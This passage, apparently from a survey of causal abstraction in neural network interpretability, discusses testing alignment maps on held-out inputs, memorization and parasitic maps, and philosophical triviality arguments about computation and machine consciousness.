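Grant and colleagues try to reduce these departures from natural states by adding a term to the DAS loss. For each intervention, they average natural states that already have the variable values the intervention should produce, and penalize the intervened state's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this term reduced the departures without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the term alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS,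 while IIA stayed above 0.99. This training also helped on classes left out of the fitting. The penalty does not distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues say that hidden pathways could remain even when the departures are smaller.

Staying among natural states also does not show that the algorithm is right. The shorter construction for the XOR network uses *a* and *b* themselves as coordinates, so every swap produces a natural state. The check finds no departure, even though the network never uses *a* separately after this layer.

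The check rejects the rival model that outputs 1 whenever V and *a* disagree if we require every swap to land exactly on a natural state. But if we allow even a tiny departure, the rival can pass again. The recombination at *t* = 14 could instead be placed at *t* = 0.3001, next to the natural state at 0.3, and the network would still give the required answer.

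## Testing the map on inputs it was not fitted to

An analyst can also test the same network, algorithm and map on new inputs. This helps with both ways a causal abstraction claim becomes empty. A wider input domain can reveal a mistake that a narrow one hid, as the input (1, 0) did for the model in which the output depended on the wrong input. New inputs also expose a map that works as a lookup table, because the table has no entries for inputs its builder never used.

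The result depends on how the analyst splits the data. A thousand inputs give a million pairs of source and base. If the analyst sets aside a random fifth of the *pairs*, each input is still the source in about 800 of the rest. A map that had stored the variable's value for each of the thousand inputs could pass every held-out test and still be useless on a new input. If the analyst instead sets aside a fifth of the *inputs*, 640,000 pairs remain for fitting. The strictest test uses the 40,000 pairs in which both inputs are new, and in the other 320,000 only one is.

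### How new is a new input?

New inputs can differ slightly or greatly from those used to fit the map. In the name task, where the model has to work out who receives something, there are at least three levels of difference.

| What is new | Example | What a map can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The combination | Both names occur in the fitting data, but not in this sentence | Stored facts about each name |
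| The items | Neither name occurs in the fitting data | Regularities of the familiar sentences |
| The form of the task | The sentence follows a new template or is in another language | Whatever the old and new forms share |

In their main experiments on this task, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for fitting and testing, but the same names could appear in both, so their scores show success on new combinations. In the equality task, they drew each object from a continuous range of vectors, so practically every test used new items.

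### A near-perfect score on a thousand cases

The clearest case of memorization involves an algorithm that reversible maps had failed to fit, the one that copies the first object in the equality task. Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA on the same interventions they had used for fitting. IIA did not rise above 0.55 with 1,280,000 interventions, but it exceeded 0.99 with 1,000.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the training set matters so much. If a map stores *m* yes-or-no answers and guesses the rest, its score on *n* training cases is about

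$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{2n}$$

A map that could store only 1,000 answers would score 1.00 on 1,000 cases and 0.5004 on 1,280,000. By the same calculation, a score of 0.55 on the larger set corresponds to 128,000 stored answers. A map that had learned a general rule would keep its score as the training set grew.

Anyone who fitted a map to 1,000 interventions and scored it on those same cases would have reported an almost perfect abstraction. Sutter and colleagues do not give that map's score on new cases. But the map fitted to far more data did little better than guessing on them, and less data is unlikely to help.

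### New names

The results on the name task are more encouraging. Sutter and colleagues repeated their experiment on Pythia-410M, fitting the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. They could no longer find an alignment on the untrained model, even with complex maps. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high.

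According to the appendix that reports the experiment, the learned map failed to generalize to new names only on the untrained model. The paper's discussion section describes the failure without limiting it to that model.

This is probably because a map fitted to an untrained model has to learn which activations happen to produce each name, which doesn't help with names it was not fitted to. A trained model has already learned to copy whichever name the context requires, so a map that changes the recorded order of two names can work for any pair.

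This eases the non-linear representation dilemma somewhat. On the ordinary split, a model that could do the task and one that could not both got perfect scores, but testing on new names separated them without restricting the maps to linear ones. So an analyst who suspects a non-linear encoding has a useful test. But the experiment covers only one algorithm and one model size. It also leaves open which map to believe on the trained model, where both maps did well, and whether a false algorithm would have passed too.

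Testing on new items was much less effective in the tasks with vectors. The high scores on untrained equality networks, and for And-Or on a network trained to run And-Or-And, occurred even though the tests used new objects. This is possibly because the new vectors come from the same continuous range as the old ones, so a map can learn a smooth rule that covers both. Names are arbitrary symbols, and an untrained network gives a map no basis for generalizing to a new one.

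### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

A variable that the model really uses should help predict when the model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They located variables using distributed alignment search with rotations, then tried to predict whether the model's answers to changed prompts were correct.

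Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the located variable, which in the name task records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name. The analyst copies the variable's value from that prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The model should now answer each of these with that prompt's own second name. If it often doesn't, it probably did not reach its answer to the new prompt in the usual way, and the method predicts that this answer is wrong.

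Huang and colleagues used five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best version of the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the last position of the prompt.

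| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name task, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions, added distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The price task also shows why new combinations alone are a weak test. On ordinary held-out prompts, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so an analyst who tested only on those prompts would have preferred the probe. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63, but counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86.

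Huang and colleagues also compared this kind of prediction with IIA. Locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two locations have a similar IIA, the analyst might prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors. This is a useful tie-breaker because the map was not fitted to make that prediction.

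The results are good evidence that the located variables are involved in how the model succeeds. They are weaker evidence for the particular algorithms, because Huang and colleagues took the algorithms from earlier work and compared the algorithms' variables with other features, not with the variables of false algorithms. The advantage was also smaller where the researchers knew little about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the high-level model captured only the shared format, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation.

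### Finding the inputs on which a claim holds

A claim may hold on some of the new inputs and fail on others, and an average score does not show which. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues look for the boundary in these steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that any failure concerns the hypothesis and not the task.
2. For every pair of inputs, swap the variable in both directions, and connect the two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.
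3. Look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected. An exact search for the largest fully connected group would take too long, so the method starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected.
4. Remove the largest group found, and search the remaining inputs if more groups are wanted.
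5. Train a classifier to assign new inputs to the groups, and repeat the swaps on those inputs.

The 98 per cent rule allows no failures in a group of 10 inputs, which has 45 pairs, but up to 24 in a group of 50, which has 1,225 pairs.

Sorting new inputs into groups can show where a map holds when its average result is mediocre. In the experiment on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, 24 per cent of pairs were connected overall, compared with 97 per cent among the new prompts that the classifier based on internal features assigned to the main group, and 81 per cent among those that the position rule assigned to it. These figures are consistent with the respective IIAs of 98 and 90 per cent. If the two directions of a swap fail independently, we would expect about 0.98² = 0.96 and 0.90² = 0.81 of the pairs to be connected.

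The groups can also suggest a better algorithm. In the GPT-2 small experiment on "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", the two groups differed in whether "o₁ and o₂" was true, so Li and colleagues made that conjunction a separate variable. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect match for it at a slightly later position in layer 7 and a partial match in layer 5. Grouping the inputs at the layer 5 location separated them by o₁, which suggested splitting the conjunction into its two parts.

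Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses this factorization and not the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". The groups support this conclusion, but Li and colleagues report searching only for o₁, o₂, o₃ and the conjunction. The evidence would be stronger if they had also searched for the second formula's variables, "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃".

Grouping inputs this way narrows the domain that a held-out test is supposed to widen. The classifier partly makes up for this by predicting which new inputs the map should work on. But Li and colleagues tested it only on new prompts of the same kind, so we do not know whether the boundary would stay in the same place if the task took a different form. They also warn that large groups may be hard to find when an algorithm has several interacting variables, because small errors accumulate.

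### What success on new inputs leaves open

A wrong account of the mechanism can still work on new inputs. In *Parasite Features*, the maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted, including those for absurd carrying rules, kept working on held-out test cases. In another example, a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, appeared to control its sentiment.

A map that links two directions through a spurious connection generalizes because each direction works on new inputs as well as old ones. Adding more inputs of the same kind does not reveal that the connection is spurious, so the analyst still needs a false algorithm as a control.

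The choice of new inputs also matters, and the person making it usually hopes the claim is true. Only swaps on which two algorithms disagree can distinguish them. In the XOR example, "V XOR *b*" and its rival agreed on twelve of the sixteen interventions, so no test set drawn from those twelve could separate them. The analyst should therefore name a rival and include inputs on which it predicts something different. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. This gave them errors to predict, but their figures describe such changes rather than typical ones.

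There is no general rule for how wide the new domain should be. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) contrasts definitions of exact abstraction that assume one fixed environment with a stricter notion from Beckers and Halpern, which requires a match in all environments. Here, an environment is a probability distribution over the values that come from outside the model, such as its inputs. If a network matches an algorithm on each of the sixteen binary inputs, the match holds however often each input occurs. But we can't infer from it how the network behaves on the input (200, 0, 1, 0), on which the hand-designed equality network fails. So even under the stricter notion, someone has to decide which inputs can occur.

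If the map fails on a new form of the task, it may have been a lookup table, the network may have switched to a different method, or the network may no longer be able to do the task. Only the first of these undermines the claim about the original domain. Measuring the network's ordinary accuracy on the new inputs helps to show whether it can still do the task.

### A worked protocol

Suppose an analyst wants to test the name-order algorithm and has 100 names and 20 sentence templates.

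1. *Split the names and templates before fitting anything.* The analyst uses 60 names and 15 templates for fitting, and another 20 names for choosing settings such as the size of the map. The last 20 names and 5 templates are for the final test.
2. *Build three test sets.* The 60 names can fill the 15 templates in 60 × 59 × 2 × 15 = 106,200 ways, counting both orders of the names and both patterns. A tenth of these prompts, set aside, test new combinations. The 20 test names give 11,400 prompts in the familiar templates and 3,800 in the new ones.
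3. *Take the base and the source from the same set.* Mixed pairs are easier, and the analyst should report them separately.
4. *Repeat everything with controls.* One is an untrained network. Another is a false algorithm in which the answer switches to the other name whenever the source and the base differ in whether the object given is food. If half the prompts mention food, this changes the answer about as often as the real algorithm does.
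5. *Run the final test once, and report every score.* The report should also include the network's own accuracy on each test set and the share of swaps that should have changed the answer.

The results might look like this (the scores are invented).

| Map, network and algorithm | Fitting data | New combinations | New names | New names and templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, trained, name order | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
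| Rotation, trained, food | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reversible, trained, name order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reversible, trained, food | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Reversible, untrained, name order | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On new combinations, the reversible map succeeds in all three cases, so its success there is not evidence about the trained network in particular. On new names, it no longer succeeds on the untrained network. But the false algorithm still scores 0.95 with this map, so the 0.97 for name order is weak evidence. The rotation's 0.90 for name order is lower but better evidence, because the false algorithm scores only 0.56 with a rotation.

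The analyst should count the names as well as the swaps when judging how certain the result is. The 11,400 prompts with new names allow millions of swaps, but they all use the same 20 names. Even if the analyst had drawn those names at random and the map worked for all 20, it could still fail for up to about 14 per cent of names in general (with 95 per cent confidence).

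## Deciding what a successful mapping shows

Suppose controls and new inputs have shown that a map passes only because it is so flexible. In the XOR network, for example, the hidden layer holds the finished answer in *u* and an arbitrary tag in *t*, yet some map matches it to a model in which V copies the first bit, *a*. People who agree about what the network does under every intervention can still disagree about whether it implements that model. They differ over whether "implements" should mean only that some map works, and over what more someone must show before a claim explains anything.

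### Is a permissive mapping empty?

Sutter and colleagues say that causal abstraction is vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode information. On the XOR network, 4,096 models that contradict one another pass the unrestricted test, so passing it is no reason to prefer one of them over another.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but resist this conclusion. They hold that explaining something causally means saying what would have happened if things had been different, and how one could change the result. A permissive mapping fully meets that standard. The map turns "set V to 1" into a definite operation on the activations, and the network then gives the output that the model predicts. The operations also combine as interventions should, since the analyst can change one variable and leave the others alone. They therefore keep a minimal notion of implementation that any such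 map can satisfy.

They also compare the theorem with results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome such results because they can use them to infer something about a system's internal structure from its success alone.

An analyst really can control the network through V, but most of that control comes from the map. To make the XOR network output 0, the analyst only has to set *u* to 0. Getting the same result through V requires a map that already contains the model's predictions. The operations also combine in an orderly way, but this doesn't help us choose between maps, because it is true of every invertible map.

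Both sides accept that the permissive claim is true, and neither thinks it identifies the network's own method. Their remaining disagreement is partly about the word "implements". Sutter and colleagues have a practical point here, because most readers of an interpretability paper will take "the network implements this algorithm" to mean more than that some map exists.

### What an explanation has to add

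Geiger and colleagues agree that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. They think a permissive mapping would be nearly all we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, but we rarely do. Researchers observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, and they may want to predict what the system will do after further training. The tasks that interest them are open-ended and often vaguely defined. An algorithm helps with these problems only if the system encodes it in "vehicles native to how the system works".

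The XOR network shows how a permissive claim can mislead someone about further training. If the hidden layer stored *a* as a separate quantity, we might expect that retraining the final layer alone could make it output *a*. This network can't do that if its final layer compares a weighted sum of *u* and *t* with a threshold. When *u* is 0, *t* is larger for *a* = 0 (0.3 against 0.2), but when *u* is 1, *t* is larger for *a* = 1 (0.4 against 0.1), so no single weight on *t* works for both values of *u*. All sixteen interchange interventions succeeded under the permissive map, so they did not reveal this limitation.

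Geiger and colleagues have another reason to expect native algorithms to predict well. People tend to propose short, general algorithms, and systems that learn to generalise may also tend to find short solutions. The researchers cite suggestive evidence that some networks begin to generalise at about the time algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

Prediction can't be the only standard, though, because the parasitic maps for absurd carrying rules also worked on held-out sums. Tests on further learning might expose some of these false accounts, but there is much less evidence from such tests.

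### Letting meaning choose the map

Several philosophers, among them Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla, have argued that what a system computes can depend on what its states represent. A device that adds a 0 to the end of a numeral doubles numbers for people who write in binary and multiplies them by ten for people who write in decimal, though its physical workings are the same in both cases. If meaning helps determine the computation, it might also rule out some maps. We could accept a map for V only if the matching coordinate represents *a*.

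This is circular if the meaning of an internal state depends on its causal role, as many philosophers think it at least partly does. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

V appears to meet all three under the permissive map, but we are judging use and misrepresentation through the map we are trying to assess. V's coordinate identifies the input, so it carries information about *a*. Changing it changes the output as the model predicts, so the network appears to use it. If we set V to 1 on the input 01, the network answers 0 when the right answer is 1, which looks like the effect of a misrepresentation. V fails when we look at the original units, because *u* alone doesn't reveal *a*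 and *t* never affects the output. That is a good reason to reject the map, but the reason is causal, and the appeal to meaning adds nothing to it.

The third condition raises a second difficulty. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair of objects as a match and answers wrongly. We would like to say that it misrepresents the pair, but another algorithm, with that exception written into it, fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. A theory of representation therefore needs a way to rank abstractions before it can help us choose one.

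The reasoning is no longer circular if something else fixes the meanings. A pocket calculator's users fix them by convention. Convention also fixes the meanings of a trained network's inputs and outputs, but the theorem already takes those as given. The network's training history might also fix the meanings of its hidden states, since training corrects errors. But training that scores only the outputs gives the same score to every algorithm that produces them, so it seems unlikely to settle what a hidden state means.

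### Letting the purpose choose the map

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps an even more liberal notion than Geiger and colleagues do. He accepts the simple mapping account, on which a bucket of water implements any program, and takes the constraints from the scientific project instead. Someone modelling a vending machine cares about real coins, real cans and the mechanism connecting them, and can ignore every other description of the machine. A computational theory of the brain would likewise start from behaviour such as conversation and use the states that neuroscientists have reason to distinguish. It would then have to predict both what a person says next and which brain state comes next. Schweizer answers "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that the bucket implements the same program, because the bucket does nothing that calls for such a theory.

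Curtis-Trudel reaches a similar view by asking what an explanation requires. Suppose a laptop's sorting time grows with the square of the list's length. We might explain this by saying that the laptop runs selection sort, and that the time would have grown more slowly if it had run mergesort. If the laptop runs every sorting algorithm at once, that contrast is lost and the explanation fails. Fixing one way of labelling the laptop's states restores the contrast. He also suggests that causal and representational accounts need not compete, because each may describe a way of labelling states that is useful for a different kind of question.

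Both proposals depend on a good reason to describe the states one way rather than another. Chip designers have such a reason because they built the circuit to distinguish two voltages. Neuroscientists can use anatomy and physiology. Language model researchers have less independent guidance about which combinations of activations to treat as states. Schweizer's requirement that the computation follow the system's causal path excludes very little until they settle this question, since the permissive map for the XOR network also passes every causal test in the set.

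Curtis-Trudel accepts that several labellings may fit the evidence, that scientists may then choose between them for convenience, and that those who use different ones may talk past each other. This seems tolerable as long as the claim is used for prediction, because each group can state its labelling and test how well it predicts.

### Which operations count as interventions?

All these positions assume that we know when someone has intervened on a variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that this is often unclear, and illustrate the problem with an imaginary dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but the distribution of A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened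 on A. She accepts that he has intervened on B alone only when he gets the result she predicted, and she then counts that result as confirming her prediction.

On a reading like Sofia's, an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the effect that the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the undisturbed data then passes every experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-looking requirements lead to this reading for any action that has an effect:

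1. If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
4. An action that creates dependencies which the model's graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

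Suppose an action counts as intervention *d*. The fourth requirement implies that its result is compatible with the graph, so some intervention *e*, perhaps one that changes every mechanism, predicts that result exactly. The third lets us add *e* to the list without affecting *d*. The first then implies that the action also counts as *e*. The second implies that *d* and *e* must predict the same thing, so the prediction for *d* was correct, and the same argument shows that no other prediction can fail.

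At least one requirement must therefore be dropped. One option is to drop the first and count only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. For example, let B be A plus independent noise, where A and the noise each have a variance of 1. A rival model on which B causes A fits the same data. Suppose an action then raises the variance of A to 4, which raises the variance of B to 5. Under the stricter rule, this counts in the rival model as an intervention on B alone. The rival model therefore predicts a variance of 1.75 for A, which is wrong because the actual variance is 4.

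Sofia's own experiment would not refute the rival model. When B is fixed at 5 and A keeps its old distribution, A and B are independent, so a defender of the rival model can say that Omar set both variables at once. Even with a sensible rule about interventions, only some experiments can distinguish the two models.

The permissive map for the XOR network is an extreme case of the first requirement. Its builder finds activations that produce the predicted output and then calls the move to those activations "setting V". Distributed alignment search does something similar during training, but the map is then frozen, so its tests on new interventions can still fail. A restriction on maps is in effect a rule about which operations count as interventions on V, and the analyst must adopt it before seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues think scientists usually rely on such rules implicitly,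 through experimental protocols and background knowledge.

### If having a mind depends on computation

Researchers who want to predict a network's behavior may be able to decide which maps to allow based on their purposes. This seems inadequate if having a mind consists in implementing the right computation, because whether someone is in pain does not appear to depend on which description an observer finds useful.

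Putnam concluded that if every rock implements every automaton without inputs, and implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds. He also concluded that if any system with the right behaviour has the right functional organisation, functionalism turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. He gave up computational functionalism, which he had done a great deal to establish. Searle concluded that computation can't be what gives a brain its mind, because computation depends on an observer and the mind does not. He allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

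Chalmers answers that implementation is objective, and that very few systems implement a complex automaton with separate parts. One object may implement several such automata, as a computer would if it ran two sophisticated AI programs at once. He suggests that a mind then belongs to the pair of system and automaton, so one piece of matter could have two minds.

The 2025 theorem revives Putnam's second conclusion for anyone who defines implementation permissively. If two networks meet the theorem's conditions for some algorithm, a functionalist who allows every invertible map can't use that algorithm to argue that one has a mind and the other doesn't. The functionalist needs a narrower class of maps, and a reason for choosing it other than its usefulness in research. Some candidates are objective enough, such as allowing only maps that use what the next layer can read in a single step, which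 doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But it is hard to see why having a mind should depend on whether a code is linear.

Chalmers describes another route to behaviourism that doesn't depend on strange maps. Suppose a system implements a complicated automaton, which in turn implements a simpler one that also accounts for all its behaviour. We might plausibly say the extra complexity is irrelevant to its mind. But by a theorem about finite automata, any two with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler one, so behaviourally equivalent systems would also be mentally equivalent. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist must either give up the principle about extra complexity or deny that automata of this simple kind are the basis of minds. Choosing the maps therefore doesn't settle how much internal detail matters.

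Schweizer avoids the problem by denying that any computation is sufficient for a mind. The argument about the bucket depends on the premise that some computation is sufficient, which he finds strange by the standards of other sciences. Geologists have no abstract formula that makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate. He argues that being a cognitive system is a matter of degree and involves many different capacities, across systems ranging from bacteria to people. This is plausible for abilities such as planning and using language, but less satisfying for consciousness, because many people think there is a fact about whether a system feels anything, however hard it is to discover. Denying that computation is sufficient also gives up the idea that attracted many people to functionalism, that the right organisation would be enough for a mind in any material.

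### Recent arguments about machine consciousness

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify fourteen objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious. They place the triviality objection among those that challenge computational functionalism without ruling out conscious computers. That seems right, because if implementing a computation is so easy that it can't be enough for consciousness, then consciousness must depend on something more, which a computer might also have.

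They also describe an objection to the usual repair of requiring the mapping to hold counterfactually. Whether a system performs a computation would then depend partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, whereas consciousness seems to depend only on what actually happens in it. The philosopher Colin Klein points out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling mechanisms that would have stayed idle anyway. Functionalists who keep the requirement must accept that two brains with exactly the same activity could differ in consciousness because of a part that neither was using, while those who drop it face the problem of Putnam's rock again.

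Some theorists accept the first option. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are causally interconnected, and even inactive parts count. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's proponents that compares three small systems, each made of three binary units. All three output 1 after eight inputs of 1 and go through the same cycle of eight overall states. They differ only in how the units are connected, and so in which pattern of unit values corresponds to which overall state. The theory assigns the first system a high degree of integration and the second a lower one. The third splits into two smaller systems and gets zero.

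An invertible recoding of the eight states turns any of these systems into any other. Someone who allows every alignment map would therefore treat the difference that this theory considers decisive as mere notation. Whether or not the theory is right, treating two systems as the same because an invertible map relates them is a substantive assumption about what matters, and a theory of consciousness may reject it.

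Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use triviality to argue against machine consciousness. They restate Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument, which extends Putnam's conclusion about rocks to consciousness. Rocks, clouds and the economy would all be conscious, the argument goes, if the right computation were enough for consciousness. They take this to be absurd and conclude that computation is not enough. They also endorse Alexander Lerchner's charge of an "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of treating a description that someone has imposed on a physical process as a property of the process.

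As it stands, the argument about rocks uses a single run, so Chalmers's counterfactual requirement blocks it. The argument's strength depends on whether consciousness can depend on counterfactuals, a question that Klein's example makes difficult.

Bishop and Nasuto also argue that computation remains relative to an observer even when we tie it closely to a physical mechanism. Their simplest example is a logic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 5 volts means "false". This example shows less than they suggest, because the two readings differ only in which voltage gets which name. The pattern of dependence between the voltages is the same under both, so a functionalist who cares about that pattern can ignore the names. Regrouping the physical states is a more serious threat because it can change the pattern,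 and the theorem relies on this freedom to regroup.

Bishop and Nasuto reply to mechanistic accounts that someone always has to choose the states, the boundaries of the system and the mapping. This is true, but the truth of a description need not depend on who chose it. Their own proposal, that consciousness depends on a self-maintaining metabolism, also requires someone to say where the organism ends and which reactions belong to it. If such choices disqualify computation, it isn't obvious why they don't disqualify metabolism. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that metabolic organisation is a physical fact that we can investigate. A functionalist can say the same about causal organisation, but only after specifying which maps preserve it.

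### Saying that two systems share a functional organisation

Suppose someone claims that a computer has the same functional organisation as a brain, and infers that it has the same kind of mind. A smaller comparison shows what the claim leaves open. Take the XOR network and a second network whose two hidden units simply hold *a* and *b*. With unrestricted maps, both implement "V copies *a*, and the output is V XOR *b*". With linear maps, only the second does. If we leave out the intermediate step and ask only whether each network computes XOR, they are alike again. The claim that they share an organisation has no definite truth value until someone specifies several things:

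- *The model they share, including its intermediate steps.* Schweizer complains that many computational claims in neuroscience leave these out. Scientists say, for instance, that a circuit in the visual system integrates eye velocity to obtain eye position, but they don't say by what procedure. That supports a claim about a shared function and not about a shared algorithm.
- *How much detail counts.* Two computers may both sort a list while one uses bubble sort and the other merge sort. A functionalist has to say whether that difference could matter to a mind, and whether the wiring between parts could matter too.
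- *The maps allowed for each system.* The same limits should apply to both. If one system needs a much more flexible map than the other, the map may be supplying the resemblance.
- *The inputs and interventions over which they match.* These should cover what each system would do in states it has not actually entered, unless the person making the claim thinks that only actual activity matters.

Chalmers calls the account of implementation the easy half of the task. The harder half is to show that the properties a computational description captures are the ones that give rise to minds, and even a complete specification doesn't show this.
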